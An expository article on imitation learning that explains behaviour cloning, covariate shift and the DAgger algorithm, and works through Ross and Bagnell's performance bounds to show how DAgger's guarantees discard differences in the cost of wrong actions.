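# Cost-Sensitive Imitation Learning: Why DAgger Ignores the Cost of Wrong Actions

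## Imitation learning, behaviour cloning and DAgger

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying an expert. The expert is often a person, but can also be a computer program that is too slow, or needs too much information, to do the job itself. The approach suits tasks that people can demonstrate but find hard to put into rules. Driving is the usual example, and Bagnell (2015) builds most of *An Invitation to Imitation* around it. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) count a self-steering vehicle of the 1980s among the earliest successes. Their later examples include table-tennis robots and the Go program AlphaGo.

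DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the standard interactive method for imitation learning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still presents it in much the same form. DAgger trains a learner to agree with the expert. In its basic form, it counts every disagreement as one error. In a driving task, for example, an action that takes the car slightly wide of the expert's line counts the same as one that puts it in a ditch. The harm this equal weighting can do depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

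### States, actions and costs

Suppose a car has to follow a country road with a ditch along one side, and a controller sets its steering angle five times a second. The *state* s is the situation at one of these moments, described by the car's position, its heading and how the road bends ahead. A learner usually sees only part of this, such as a camera image, and the literature often calls that the "state" too. The *action* a is the steering angle. A *policy* π is a rule that picks an action in each state. The expert's policy is π*, and Π is the set of policies the learner can represent, such as all linear functions from pixel values to steering angles. The *horizon* T is the number of decisions in one run, so a 200-second drive has T = 1,000.

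The *task cost* C(s,a) is the immediate harm, from 0 to 1, of taking action a in state s. For a car, it could be 0 in the lane, 0.1 with a wheel on the gravel and 1 in the ditch. The *total cost* J(π) is the expected sum of task costs over a run of policy π. Suppose a policy spends an average of 20 decisions per run on the gravel and, in one run out of ten, ends up in the ditch with 300 decisions left. Its total cost is 20 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 300 × 1 = 32, of which the ditch accounts for 30.

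Ross and colleagues write the same quantity as J(π) = T · E[C(s,π(s))], where the average is over the states that π itself visits. The policy therefore affects J(π) both through the action it picks in each state and through its earlier actions, which helped determine which state the car is in.

In many applications, the task cost C either cannot be specified or cannot be observed during training. The learner does observe the expert's choices, so training minimises a *surrogate loss* ℓ instead. The simplest surrogate is the *disagreement loss*, or 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the learner's action differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise; ε denotes its average. For a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, where two drivers almost never agree exactly, a common choice is the squared difference between the angles. Ross and colleagues note that the cost and the surrogate can be the same function.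 This is true of the disagreement loss when the whole task is to predict the expert's choices.

A learner's performance depends on how often it errs, in which states it errs, and how much each error costs. A single error rate captures at most one of these. A learner that disagrees with the expert in one of every hundred decisions in the middle of the road may disagree in half of them with two wheels on the gravel, so the error rate means little unless we know whose driving produced the states. The error rate also doesn't measure cost. Two learners can each make ten errors per run on the same road, but one makes them all on a straight, where the car drifts slightly and comes back, while the other makes them at the bend beside the ditch.

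The cost of an error can also be delayed. A car that turns half a second too late at a bend is still on the road at that moment, and C for that decision may well be 0, but a few decisions later the car is in the ditch. The cost assigned to an error should therefore include its later consequences, which are harder to measure than the immediate cost and depend on who steers from then on.

### Behaviour cloning and covariate shift

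*Behaviour cloning*, the oldest approach to imitation learning, treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning. The expert drives, the system records each state with the expert's action, and a learning algorithm finds the policy in Π with the smallest average surrogate loss on those records. Once the recording is over, training requires no access to the car and no further help from the expert.

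Osa and colleagues are referring to the vehicle ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University on a converted Chevrolet van. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version whose network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and passed it through five hidden units to thirty output units, each representing a steering direction. A person drove the van at about four miles an hour for about five minutes while the network trained on the live images. The network could then steer at up to twenty miles an hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road that were not used in training.

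Pomerleau saw that a competent driver keeps to the centre of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of a van recovering after it has strayed. The network will sometimes stray, and it would not have learned how to steer back. He therefore generated the missing examples. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to produce fourteen more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to six degrees off course, and a simple steering model calculated the correction that would return it to the driver's path. This works well when the geometry is simple enough to compute both the image and the right response.

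The states in the training data differ from the states that the learner's own actions lead to, a problem known as *covariate shift*. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) describes how a wrong action in an unfamiliar state usually takes the robot further from its training data, where its next actions are even worse. This does not happen in ordinary supervised learning, where mislabelling one photograph does not change the next one.

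Bagnell rules out both a weak model and too little data as the cause of such failures in a learner that steers a car in a video game from screen images. A linear model was good enough to predict the steering. The error on held-out recordings was close to the error on the training recordings, so the model had not simply memorised its examples, and training on a much larger set of recordings did not stop the car from leaving the road. The learner drove badly on its own even though it was accurate on the expert's states. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon.

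The severity of the shift varies a good deal in practice. AlphaGo's designers first trained its policy network by plain supervised learning on 30 million recorded positions and obtained a competitive player, which they then improved by other means. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the benchmarks commonly used to test imitation methods were too simple to produce the harder kinds of compounding error, and that naive behaviour cloning did excellently on them. They argue that the problem is worst where the learner's decisions feed back into its own inputs. For example, a driver's steering angle barely changes within a fifth of a second, so a learner that receives the previous angle as an input can score very well on recordings by repeating it. On the road, the previous angle is the learner's own, so repeating it perpetuates any mistake the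 learner has just made.

Mehta and colleagues address covariate shift without new data by shaping the policy so that its behaviour converges back towards the demonstrations. The line of work that led to DAgger instead changes where the data come from.

### How DAgger works

The most direct way to train a learner on the states it reaches itself is to build the policy one decision at a time. The learner fits a policy for the first decision from ordinary demonstrations. It then makes that decision itself, and the expert's response becomes the training data for the second decision. This repeats until the last step. Ross and Bagnell called this forward training in 2010. Each policy is used on the same kind of states it was trained on. But the method needs a separate policy for every step, which means a thousand policies for the country road, and there is no usable controller until the last one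 is trained.

In the same paper they proposed SMILe (stochastic mixing iterative learning), which begins with the expert in full control and in each round shifts a little probability from the expert to a newly trained policy. The final policy chooses at random among all the policies trained so far. Some are worse than others, and a car that picks a bad one at the wrong moment may go off the road.

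DAgger avoids both difficulties and returns one deterministic policy. It proceeds as follows.

1. The expert drives the road. The system records each state with the expert's action and fits a policy to the records. Up to this point DAgger is identical to behaviour cloning.
2. The learner drives, using the policy it has just acquired, and reaches whatever states its own steering leads to.
3. For each of these states the expert supplies the action it would have taken. The system records this label but does not carry it out. If the learner is heading for the gravel, the car goes onto the gravel, and the expert's corrections there enter the data too.
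4. The system adds the new pairs of state and expert action to all the earlier ones.
5. The learning algorithm trains a new policy on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2 for a set number of rounds, N.
6. Out of the policies that the rounds have produced, the system returns the one that does best on validation, that is, in a test on fresh runs.

After a few rounds the data contain pairs that no demonstration would have produced, such as a car with two wheels on the gravel and the label "steer left". The early records stay in the collection because a learner trained only on the latest round could forget how to drive in situations it had already mastered. Pooling all the data is one way to get this stability, but Osa and colleagues point out that any *no-regret learner* will work, meaning an online learner whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight.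 In practice, people often update large models by gradient descent on each new batch.

Step 2 has an optional refinement. In the early rounds the learner may drive so badly that it spends its time in states a better policy would never see, and labels for those states are largely useless. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert make some of the decisions during data collection. In round i the car follows the mixture βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)πᵢ, where πᵢ is the learner's current policy and βᵢ is the probability that the car carries out the expert's action. Setting β₁ = 1 gives the pure expert data of step 1. After that, β can drop straight to 0 or shrink by a constant factor p each round, so that βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹. With p = 0.5 the expert makes about 3 per cent of the decisions by the sixth round, and with p = 0.9 it still makes about 13 per cent in the twentieth. The theory requires only that the average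 of β over the rounds tends to zero. But even a small β matters over a long run, because at β = 0.01 the expert would step in about ten times in a thousand decisions, often enough to keep the car out of places where it would otherwise have ended up.

The final choice is necessary because the last policy may not be the best. Ross and colleagues prove their guarantee for some policy in the sequence, in particular the one with the lowest surrogate loss on the states it visits itself. A policy drawn at random from the sequence satisfies the same guarantee on average, and Bagnell remarks that in practice the last one is often good enough.

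The task cost C appears in none of these steps. The system stores each state with the expert's action, but not how bad the other actions would have been. Retraining minimises disagreement with the expert on the stored pairs, the schedule for β depends on the round, and the theorem's selection rule uses the surrogate loss. An engineer who can measure crashes could use them as the validation test to choose among the trained policies, but those policies would still have been trained without any measure of crashes.

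DAgger weights states by how often the runs reach them, not by the cost of a wrong action there. If a car sits in the ditch for 300 decisions, the dataset gains 300 pairs from the ditch and only one from the late turn that put it there.

Ignoring cost has a practical advantage, since nobody has to write a cost function before training. The expert's labels also reflect cost indirectly, because a driver steers away from a ditch to avoid damaging the car. But the labels don't show how much worse each wrong action is than the right one. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) say that methods of this family "neither require nor benefit from information about the cost of actions". They set out to fix this, and use the example of driving along a cliff to show the danger. Bagnell similarly acknowledges that the real goal in driving is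 to avoid crashes, and that agreement with the teacher is a proxy for it.

### The experiments of 2011

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. The experiments used only linear models and little data by today's standards, so they are now of historical interest, but they established the method's reputation. Their scoring methods differed.

Super Tux Kart is a 3D racing game. A human expert steered with an analogue joystick on Star Track, a course that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. The learner received each screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels and computed a steering value from the pixel colours five times a second, while the kart drove at a fixed speed. Training minimised the squared difference between this value and the expert's joystick position. Each round added one lap, or roughly 1,000 data points, and both interactive methods,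 SMILe and DAgger, ran for twenty rounds. DAgger used the simplest schedule, in which the expert drives only in the first round.

The score was the average number of falls per lap. Behaviour cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. Bagnell gives its rate as three to four falls per lap. SMILe still fell about twice per lap after twenty rounds, which Ross and colleagues attribute in part to the randomness of its policy. After five rounds DAgger almost never fell, and after fifteen it had a policy that never did.

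Falls are a task cost, and DAgger reduced them to zero even though its training loss did not record them. This is good evidence that agreement with the driver can be an excellent stand-in for task cost. The setting was favourable, though. A linear policy could follow this driver closely, and when a learner can do that, few errors remain to weigh by cost. The game also returned a fallen kart to the middle of the track, so each fall counted once and the run continued from a familiar position, whereas a real car in a ditch would stay there.

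In Super Mario Bros., Mario must cross a stage without touching enemies, falling into gaps or running out of time. The expert was a near-optimal planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact result of each button press. The learner instead used 27,152 binary features, most of them describing the current and recent images, and four linear classifiers, one each for the left, right, jump and speed buttons. Training again ran for twenty rounds, each supplying 5,000 data points from randomly generated easy stages. The score was the average distance Mario covered before he died, finished or reached the sixty-second limit, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

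Behaviour cloning stagnated here too, because its demonstrations never showed Mario pressed up against an obstacle. The planner always jumps well before it reaches one, but the cloned controller often ran into obstacles and got stuck there. The interactive methods reached the same position in their own runs, received labels for it and eventually learned to get free. DAgger covered 2,980 units on average with the expert in control for the first round only, and 3,030 with p = 0.5, the best of the nine values of p that Ross and colleagues tried. They suggest that p = 0.5 did slightly better because, without the expert's help, the early rounds filled up with records of Mario stuck in one place. With p = 0.9, learning was much slower, and performance was still rising when the experiment ended.

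DAgger also beat SMILe and SEARN, an earlier method for predicting structured outputs such as parse trees, at every setting of SEARN's mixing parameter that Ross and colleagues tried. The original SEARN accounts for an action's later cost, but they ran it with an approximation under which it differed from SMILe only in how it updated its mixture weights. The experiment therefore compares ways of combining policies and is not evidence that ignoring costs works better.

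Distance travelled also measures task performance. It is a gain, but subtracting it from the length of the stage turns it into a cost. The measure is coarse because a Mario who stands against a wall until the clock runs out scores the same as one who falls into a gap at that spot, although a designer might care about the difference.

In the handwriting task, the learner reads a word from images of its letters, from left to right, and uses its guess at the previous letter to help with the next, so one misreading can cause another. The correct letters serve as the expert's actions. The data comprised about 6,600 words with some 52,000 characters, split into ten parts, with each part used in turn for testing and the other nine for training. A classifier that read each letter on its own got 82 per cent of the characters right. Training with the true previous letter as an extra input, which is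 equivalent to behaviour cloning, raised this to 83.6 per cent, and DAgger reached 85.5 per cent. SEARN at its better settings did about as well as DAgger. Ross and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the learner's own guesses affect only a small part of the input, a single letter alongside a whole image, so errors do less harm than in driving.

Character accuracy measures only agreement with the correct letters. It is also the goal of this task, since each wrong letter counts as one error in both the final score and the disagreement loss. DAgger therefore had no separate cost to ignore here.

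## Ross and Bagnell's bounds on the loss of performance

Ross and Bagnell proved upper bounds on J(π) − J(π*), the learner's total cost minus the expert's, for a learner that disagrees with the expert in an average fraction ε of its decisions. For behaviour cloning, the bound grows with the square of the horizon T. For DAgger, it grows with T times a constant u, which measures how much a single wrong action can add to the total cost. The task cost C appears in both proofs, but one step of DAgger's proof replaces it with u, which removes the differences between one error and another.

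### The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning

Ross and Bagnell proved the bound for cloning in 2010. Let ε be the average disagreement loss of π on the states that the expert visits. Then, for any task cost between 0 and 1,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The proof, which Attia and Dayan (2018) reproduce in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*, follows the learner up to its first mistake. Suppose the learner and the expert drive the same road under the same conditions, so that a gust of wind hits both cars alike. The two cars stay in the same state until the learner first disagrees with the expert. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner disagrees in the state the expert reaches at decision t. These probabilities average ε over the T decisions, so they sum to Tε. The learner's first disagreement happens in a state that the expert also reaches, so the probability that it falls on decision t is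 at most εₜ. The probability that the learner has disagreed at least once by decision t is therefore at most ε₁ + … + εₜ, which is at most Tε.

Until that first disagreement, the learner incurs the same cost as the expert. From then on, the proof assumes the worst case, a cost of 1 at every decision. The learner's expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε at each decision and at most T × Tε = T²ε over all T decisions. T is squared because the first mistake can happen at any of the T decisions and can then raise the cost of up to T decisions.

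The T²ε bound is loose when mistakes are spread evenly over the run, because a late mistake leaves little time for further loss. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), notes on a lecture by Bagnell, counts only the decisions that remain after each mistake and arrives at εT(T − 1)/2, about half as much. The loss can reach the full T²ε when all the mistakes fall at the start.

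Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which the learner's cost is

J(π) = (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε,

and this equals the bound if the expert's own cost is zero. A fork at the very start of the road produces the same formula. With probability εT the learner takes the wrong branch, which has no exit and costs 1 at every decision. Otherwise it agrees with the expert for the whole run. Its disagreement on the expert's states is εT at the first decision and 0 at the others, so the average is ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001 the learner goes wrong in one run out of ten and then pays 100, which contributes 10 to its expected cost. No proof, however clever, could bring the general bound below that.

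Errors can also pile up where no single mistake is fatal. Vodrahalli (2017), in *Imitation Learning*, describes a game with two buttons, 0 and 1, which goes as follows in a slightly adapted form. Each round shows a picture of a digit. In the first round the right button is the digit in the picture. In later rounds a 1 in the picture means that the right button is the opposite of the previous right answer, and a 0 means that it is the same. The expert always knows the previous right answer, but the learner sees only the button it pressed itself. If it slips once, all its later answers come out inverted until it happens to slip again. Ross and colleagues quote a formula by Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes in sequences of this kind:

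T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, it gives about 4.7 wrong buttons per run. An engineer who tested the learner on correct histories would expect 0.1.

The cloning bound is uninformative once εT reaches 1, because T²ε is then at least T and no policy can cost more than T. On the country road with its thousand decisions, this happens at an error rate of one in a thousand. A cloned driver that accurate may still drive well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

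### Forward training and SMILe

The cloning bound has a second factor of T because it is unknown what the learner does once it has left the expert's states. Forward training avoids this problem by using a separate policy for each decision, so that the error rate measured in training is also the error rate when the learner runs. Duisterhof and colleagues argue that if the learner errs with probability ε at each decision, and one error can add at most u to the cost of the rest of the run, the expected extra cost is at most εu per decision and uTε in total.

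In round n, SMILe moves a probability of α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ from the expert to the newly trained policy. After n rounds, the expert makes a fraction (1 − α)ⁿ of the decisions. At the end, the designer removes the expert's share and rescales the others to sum to 1.

SMILe's guarantee is nearly linear in T for some classes of problem, but it requires α on the order of 1/T² and on the order of T² log T rounds. With α that small, a newly added policy is unlikely to make even one decision in a given run, so the states hardly change from one round to the next. For T = 100, ignoring constants, α would be 0.0001 and training would take about 46,000 rounds. The 2011 experiments used α = 0.1 and twenty rounds, far outside the range the theorem covers. DAgger's theorem requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, which was one of the algorithm's main attractions.

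### The performance difference lemma

The linear bounds depend on knowing what one error costs, and that depends on who drives afterwards. Ross and Bagnell settle this by handing the wheel to the expert. The *expert's cost-to-go* Q*(s,a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and letting the expert act from then until the end of the run. The *extra cost* of an action is its cost-to-go minus that of the expert's own choice:

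A(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,π*(s)).

Both quantities also depend on how many decisions remain, because a car that enters the ditch early spends longer in it. The expert's action always has an extra cost of 0.

The performance difference lemma, which goes back to work by Kakade and Langford in 2002, states that the extra costs of the learner's actions add up exactly to its loss of performance. In the proof, the learner hands over to the expert one decision later each time. Let Jₖ be the total cost of a run in which the learner makes the first k decisions and the expert makes the rest. J₀ is then the expert's total cost J(π*), and J_T is the learner's, J(π). The difference between them is a sum of small changes:

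J(π) − J(π*) = (J₁ − J₀) + (J₂ − J₁) + … + (J_T − J_{T−1}).

Now compare a run that the learner hands over after decision t with one that it hands over after decision t − 1. The learner makes the first t − 1 decisions in both, so both arrive at decision t with the same distribution of states. From decision t + 1 onwards the expert drives in both. They differ only in who makes decision t. The change Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁ is therefore the average extra cost of the learner's action at decision t, taken over the states that the learner reaches at that point. Adding up the changes gives the lemma:

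J(π) − J(π*) = Σₜ E[A(sₜ, π(sₜ))], where the sum runs over t = 1, …, T and sₜ is the state the learner reaches at decision t.

Suppose driving a stretch of road takes five decisions, and the expert incurs no cost. No single action can take a car from the lane straight into the ditch, but a car with a wheel on the gravel will end up in the ditch unless the driver steers back at once.

| Decision | State and learner's action | Cost at this decision | Total cost of the run if the expert takes over next | Extra cost of the action |
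|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the lane, steers as the expert would | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | In the lane, steers slightly wide | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | One wheel on the gravel, fails to steer back | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | In the ditch, turns left where the expert would turn right | 1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 5 | In the ditch, steers as the expert would | 1 | 2.1 | 0 |

The immediate costs and the extra costs both add up to 2.1, but they fall on different decisions. The immediate costs fall almost entirely on decisions 4 and 5, when no action can save the car. Of the extra costs, 2.0 falls on decision 3, the last moment at which a different action would have kept the car on the road. Decision 2 has an extra cost of only 0.1, even though it led to the gravel, because an expert who took over there would have brought the car back. The learner did not, and in the lemma that failure counts toward decision 3. This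 is why the sum is exact even though the expert never actually takes over.

Ross and Bagnell note in their 2014 paper that the lemma holds for any two policies, so the expert need not be optimal. If the expert habitually chooses a bad action and the learner chooses a better one, the extra cost of the learner's action is negative and counts in the learner's favor.

### From extra costs to the recoverability constant

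The *recoverability constant* u is the largest extra cost of any single action in the states the learner visits. With it, the linear bound takes three lines:

1. J(π) − J(π*) = Σₜ E[A(sₜ, π(sₜ))]
2. ≤ Σₜ u · P(π(sₜ) ≠ π*(sₜ))
3. = uTε.

Line 1 is the lemma. In line 2, an action that agrees with the expert contributes 0, as before, and an action that disagrees contributes u, whatever its own extra cost was. The probabilities in line 2 add up to the expected number of disagreements per run, which is Tε when ε is the average disagreement on the learner's own states. The resulting bound,

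J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

is the theorem that Ross and colleagues published in 2011, in a slightly more general form than the one of 2010, so that it applies to any policy with a low error rate on its own states.

The step from line 1 to line 2 removes the differences in cost. In the five-decision run, the learner disagrees with the expert three times, with extra costs of 0.1, 2.0 and 0. The largest extra cost of any action available in the states it visited is 2.0, so u = 2. In line 2, each disagreement counts as 2, so the harmless turn of the wheel in the ditch counts as much as the failure to leave the gravel. The total is 6, nearly three times the true loss of 2.1.

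The exact loss of performance is the expected number of disagreements multiplied by the average extra cost per disagreement, which in the example is 3 × 0.7. The bound replaces this average with the maximum. This makes little difference if all errors cost about the same. But if one error in a thousand is fatal and the others are trivial, the bound can be too high by a factor of nearly a thousand. The bound would be the same if the learner made as many errors but made them all where errors are fatal.

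The same step also discards two less important pieces of information. It ignores negative extra costs, so a learner that improves on the expert by disagreeing with it gets a worse bound. It also ignores which actions the learner actually takes, because u covers every action available in the visited states. A car that passes close to the ditch on every lap has a large u even if its policy would never jerk the wheel towards the ditch. The proof would still hold if u were the largest extra cost among the learner's actual actions, but a designer can seldom find that value before the learner has driven.

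Training often minimises a smooth surrogate loss rather than the disagreement loss. The theorem still holds if the surrogate is never smaller than the disagreement loss, because ε then never underestimates how often the learner disagrees with the expert.

The two bounds define ε differently. In the cloning theorem, ε is the error rate on the expert's states, whereas in the linear bound it is the error rate on the learner's own. Attia and Dayan's survey uses the expert's states in both, but the two-button game shows that this cannot be right for the linear bound. In that game, a round costs 1 for a wrong button and 0 for a right one, and an expert who took over would press the right button immediately, so u = 1. With the error rate of 0.001 on correct histories, the linear bound would be 0.1, yet the learner presses 4.7 wrong buttons. On its own histories, the learner's error rate is about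 0.047, and the bound becomes 1 × 100 × 0.047 = 4.7, which matches the true cost. A low ε on the learner's own states is therefore a much stronger condition than a low error on recordings.

### How a no-regret learner yields DAgger's theorem

The states a policy visits aren't known until it has driven, and they change whenever training changes the policy. Minimising the error on the learner's own states directly is therefore hard. Even if the loss is convex for each fixed state, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one, the combined problem is not convex. Ross and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the rounds of DAgger as an online learning game.

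In online learning, a player chooses a policy in each round and only then finds out the loss function for that round. The loss functions can change in any way, even maliciously. In DAgger the player is the training algorithm, and the loss function of round i is

ℓᵢ(π) = the average surrogate loss of π on the states that πᵢ visits.

This function is defined for every policy in Π, since the system can check any policy against the expert's labels for the states that πᵢ reached. The player incurs ℓᵢ(πᵢ), the loss of πᵢ on its own states, which is the quantity the linear bound requires.

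The player's *average regret* after N rounds is its average loss minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. Write εN for the second of these:

εN = the smallest average of ℓ₁(π), …, ℓN(π) that any one policy π in Π achieves.

For a no-regret learner the average regret is at most some γN that shrinks to zero as N grows. The rest takes one line. The best policy in the sequence has a loss no greater than the average, so for at least one πᵢ,

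ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ εN + γN.

At least one of the policies is thus nearly as good on its own states as the best fixed policy is on the pooled states of all the rounds. Putting this into the linear bound gives an extra cost of at most uT(εN + γN). With enough rounds to make uTγN a constant, this is DAgger's theorem:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTεN + O(1),

where π̂ is the best policy in the sequence and O(1) is a quantity that does not grow with T. DAgger's own retraining rule fits into this scheme as *follow-the-leader*, the strategy of always choosing the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. This is what fitting a policy to the whole collection of labels amounts to.

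If the expert sometimes acts during data collection, the pooled states are not exactly those the learner would reach alone. When the expert acts at each decision with probability β, it takes no part in a run of T decisions with probability (1 − β)ᵀ. For T = 100 and β = 0.01 this is only 37 per cent, so the expert changes the course of up to 63 runs in a hundred. Ross and colleagues show that the two distributions of states differ by at most 2Tβ, in a measure that never exceeds 2, so the bound is useful only when β is below 1/T. If β shrinks by a constant factor each round, the early rounds add a penalty of order (log T)/N to the loss, which approaches zero as the number of rounds N grows.

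### The conditions on εN, the loss and the number of rounds

εN is the error of the best policy in Π on the states collected during training, not the error rate that DAgger achieves. It depends on Π at least as much as on the algorithm. In the realizable case, where some policy in Π matches the expert everywhere, εN = 0 for the disagreement loss, and only the constant term of the bound remains. If no policy in Π can match the expert, εN stays above some floor however long training lasts, and the bound grows with the horizon. A designer cannot know εN in advance, because it depends on which states the policies of the N rounds will visit.

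Ross and colleagues also assume that the surrogate loss is bounded and *strongly convex*. A strongly convex function curves upwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola, so it has a single lowest point, and adding one more batch of data to a large collection moves that point only slightly. This keeps follow-the-leader from changing policy abruptly. Without strong convexity, follow-the-leader can fail. Suppose Π contains just two policies, and in every round the current leader has a loss of 1 and the other policy a loss of 0. The lead then changes every round or two. Follow-the-leader loses 1 every time, while either policy on its own would have lost about half as much, so the regret never shrinks. In DAgger this would happen if each policy steered the car into exactly the places where the other drives better.

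The disagreement loss jumps from 0 to 1 and is not convex, so the surrogate in the theorem has to be a smooth function lying above it, and εN may be well above the lowest achievable rate of disagreement. Large neural networks don't meet the condition either, because their loss is not convex in their weights. *Safety Meets Speed* (2025), on neural controllers that imitate a slower controller with built-in safety constraints, still uses both the quadratic and the linear bound. The proof relies on follow-the-leader because the total regret of that strategy grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but the method accepts any supervised learner. For neural networks, the theorem explains why the method is sensible but doesn't guarantee the performance of the particular network it produces.

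For strongly convex losses, γN falls roughly as 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors, so N must grow in proportion to uT to keep uTγN constant. With T = 100, this requires on the order of 200 rounds for u = 2 and 10,000 for u = 100. These counts assume unlimited data in each round. With only m runs per round, chance variation in the sampled states adds a term of about √(2 log(1/δ)/(mN)) to the loss, if the surrogate never exceeds 1 and the guarantee is to hold with probability 1 − δ. Reducing this term below 1/(uT) takes about 2u²T² log(1/δ) runs in total, or roughly 240,000 for u = 2, T = 100 and δ = 0.05.

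The kart learner stopped falling off its track after fifteen laps. The number of rounds in the theorem is a worst-case figure, and Ross and colleagues expected a finer analysis to show that about T log(1/δ) rounds are enough to bring the surrogate loss close to its limit. Still, the success of the early experiments does not follow from the theorem, which gives no useful guarantee after only twenty rounds.

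Ross and Bagnell suggested in 2014 that the last policy in the sequence would also perform well once the distribution of visited states converges. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* shows that it does not always converge, with a simple example in which training on the cost-to-go produces a diverging sequence of policies. Whether the policies diverge depends on a stability constant of the problem. When they do, the guarantee still holds for the best policy in the sequence and, on average, for a policy drawn at random from the sequence for each run.

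### When the expert can recover from an error

How much DAgger's bound improves on cloning depends on u. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner disagrees with the expert 0.1 times per run on average, and the cloning bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10. If an error adds at most 2 to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards (u = 2), DAgger's bound is 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2, a fiftieth of the cloning bound. If an error can add 100 (u = 100), DAgger's bound is 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10, the same as for cloning.

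These figures leave out the O(1) term, which can be larger than 0.2 unless training runs for many more rounds. They also use the same ε for both methods, although ε is measured on the expert's states for cloning and on the learner's states for DAgger. Reaching 0.001 on the learner's states may well be harder, since they include the gravel and the awkward angles that the expert avoids.

The simplest case where u is near 1 is a task that only requires predicting the expert's choices. A wrong choice costs 1, and the expert makes no further mistakes after taking over, so u is at most 1. In the handwriting task, each misread letter counts once, whatever came before it. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) assumes a similar property, which it calls one-step recoverability, for programs that a model writes and revises over several attempts. A bad draft wastes a turn, but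 an expert could still write a correct program in the next one. Its proof combines the performance difference lemma with DAgger's reduction, and the extra cost of each turn drops out because it is at most 1.

In physical tasks recovery usually takes longer. If the expert halves the remaining damage with each decision after an error, the error costs at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Ross and colleagues state more generally that if the effect of an error fades at a rate δ per decision, u is of the order of 1/(1 − e^−δ), however long the run. This δ is a rate of recovery, not the δ in the sample counts. When recovery is slow, the bound helps little. At δ = 0.01 the formula gives about 100, which for a run of 100 decisions is as bad as no recovery.

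Duisterhof and colleagues contrast walking across a flat field with walking along a narrow mountain ridge. A walker may misplace one step in ten in both places. In the field the next step corrects the error, so u is small. On the ridge a single misstep can be fatal, and the bound is useful only if ε is very low. An action can cost at most 1 at each remaining decision, so u never exceeds T. It comes close to T when an early error leads to a place that nobody can leave and that costs 1 at every decision, like the wrong branch of the fork.

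*How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) restates the result in terms of the data required. With N recorded runs of the expert and |S| possible states, the loss of performance under DAgger is on the order of u|S|T/N, where u replaces one factor of T in the quadratic result. When u is close to T, the loss is on the same order as for cloning.

This return is more than a weakness of the proof, because *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that querying the expert during training cannot improve on cloning in the worst case. Its argument uses problems in which the learner eventually meets states for which it has no label and cannot recover from a wrong guess there, so expert labels for the states after the mistake don't help. Sharper recent bounds, such as those in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), revise the comparison for learners that can match the expert, but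 they also depend on the properties of the problem.

The value of u also depends on how the designer writes the cost. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the cloning proof to tasks that end in success or failure, such as picking up an object, where the only cost comes at the end. The learner makes a mistake during a run with probability at most Tε, and a failed run costs 1 in total, so plain cloning loses at most Tε. A mistake can add at most 1 to the cost, so u is at most 1 even if the learner can't recover from the mistake.

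The cost of the ditch can be defined in either way. If the car incurs a cost of 1 for every decision it makes in the ditch, an early crash on the country road adds nearly 1,000, and u is close to T. If it incurs a cost of 1 only once, for the crash itself, u is at most about 1. The danger is the same, but the unit is different, and a total cost of 0.1 now means a crash in one run out of ten. Whether a small u is reassuring therefore depends on the scale of the cost. u is near T only if an error is irreversible and keeps adding cost for the rest of the run.

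### One bound for every task cost

Neither theorem requires knowing the task cost in advance. The proofs use the fact that C lies between 0 and 1, and the policy learns from the expert's labels. The same trained policy therefore has a guarantee for every such cost function, including ones nobody considered during training. If costs range from 0 to a larger number L, the cloning bound becomes LT²ε, as Vodrahalli states it, and u grows by the same factor.

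Suppose one owner of the car cares only about the ditch and another only about scratches from the hedge. Both can use the same T and εN to compute a bound for the policy that DAgger returned. Their bounds differ only in u, which may be several hundred for the first owner and 1 for the second, whose cost function counts each scratch once. The number of rounds after which the theorem applies also differs, because it grows with u. Since u is at most T, on the order of T² rounds are enough for all cost functions between 0 and 1, given unlimited data in each round.

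Knowing where the ditch is can lower u in the first owner's bound if the expert turns out to recover more easily than feared, but it doesn't change which policy training selects.

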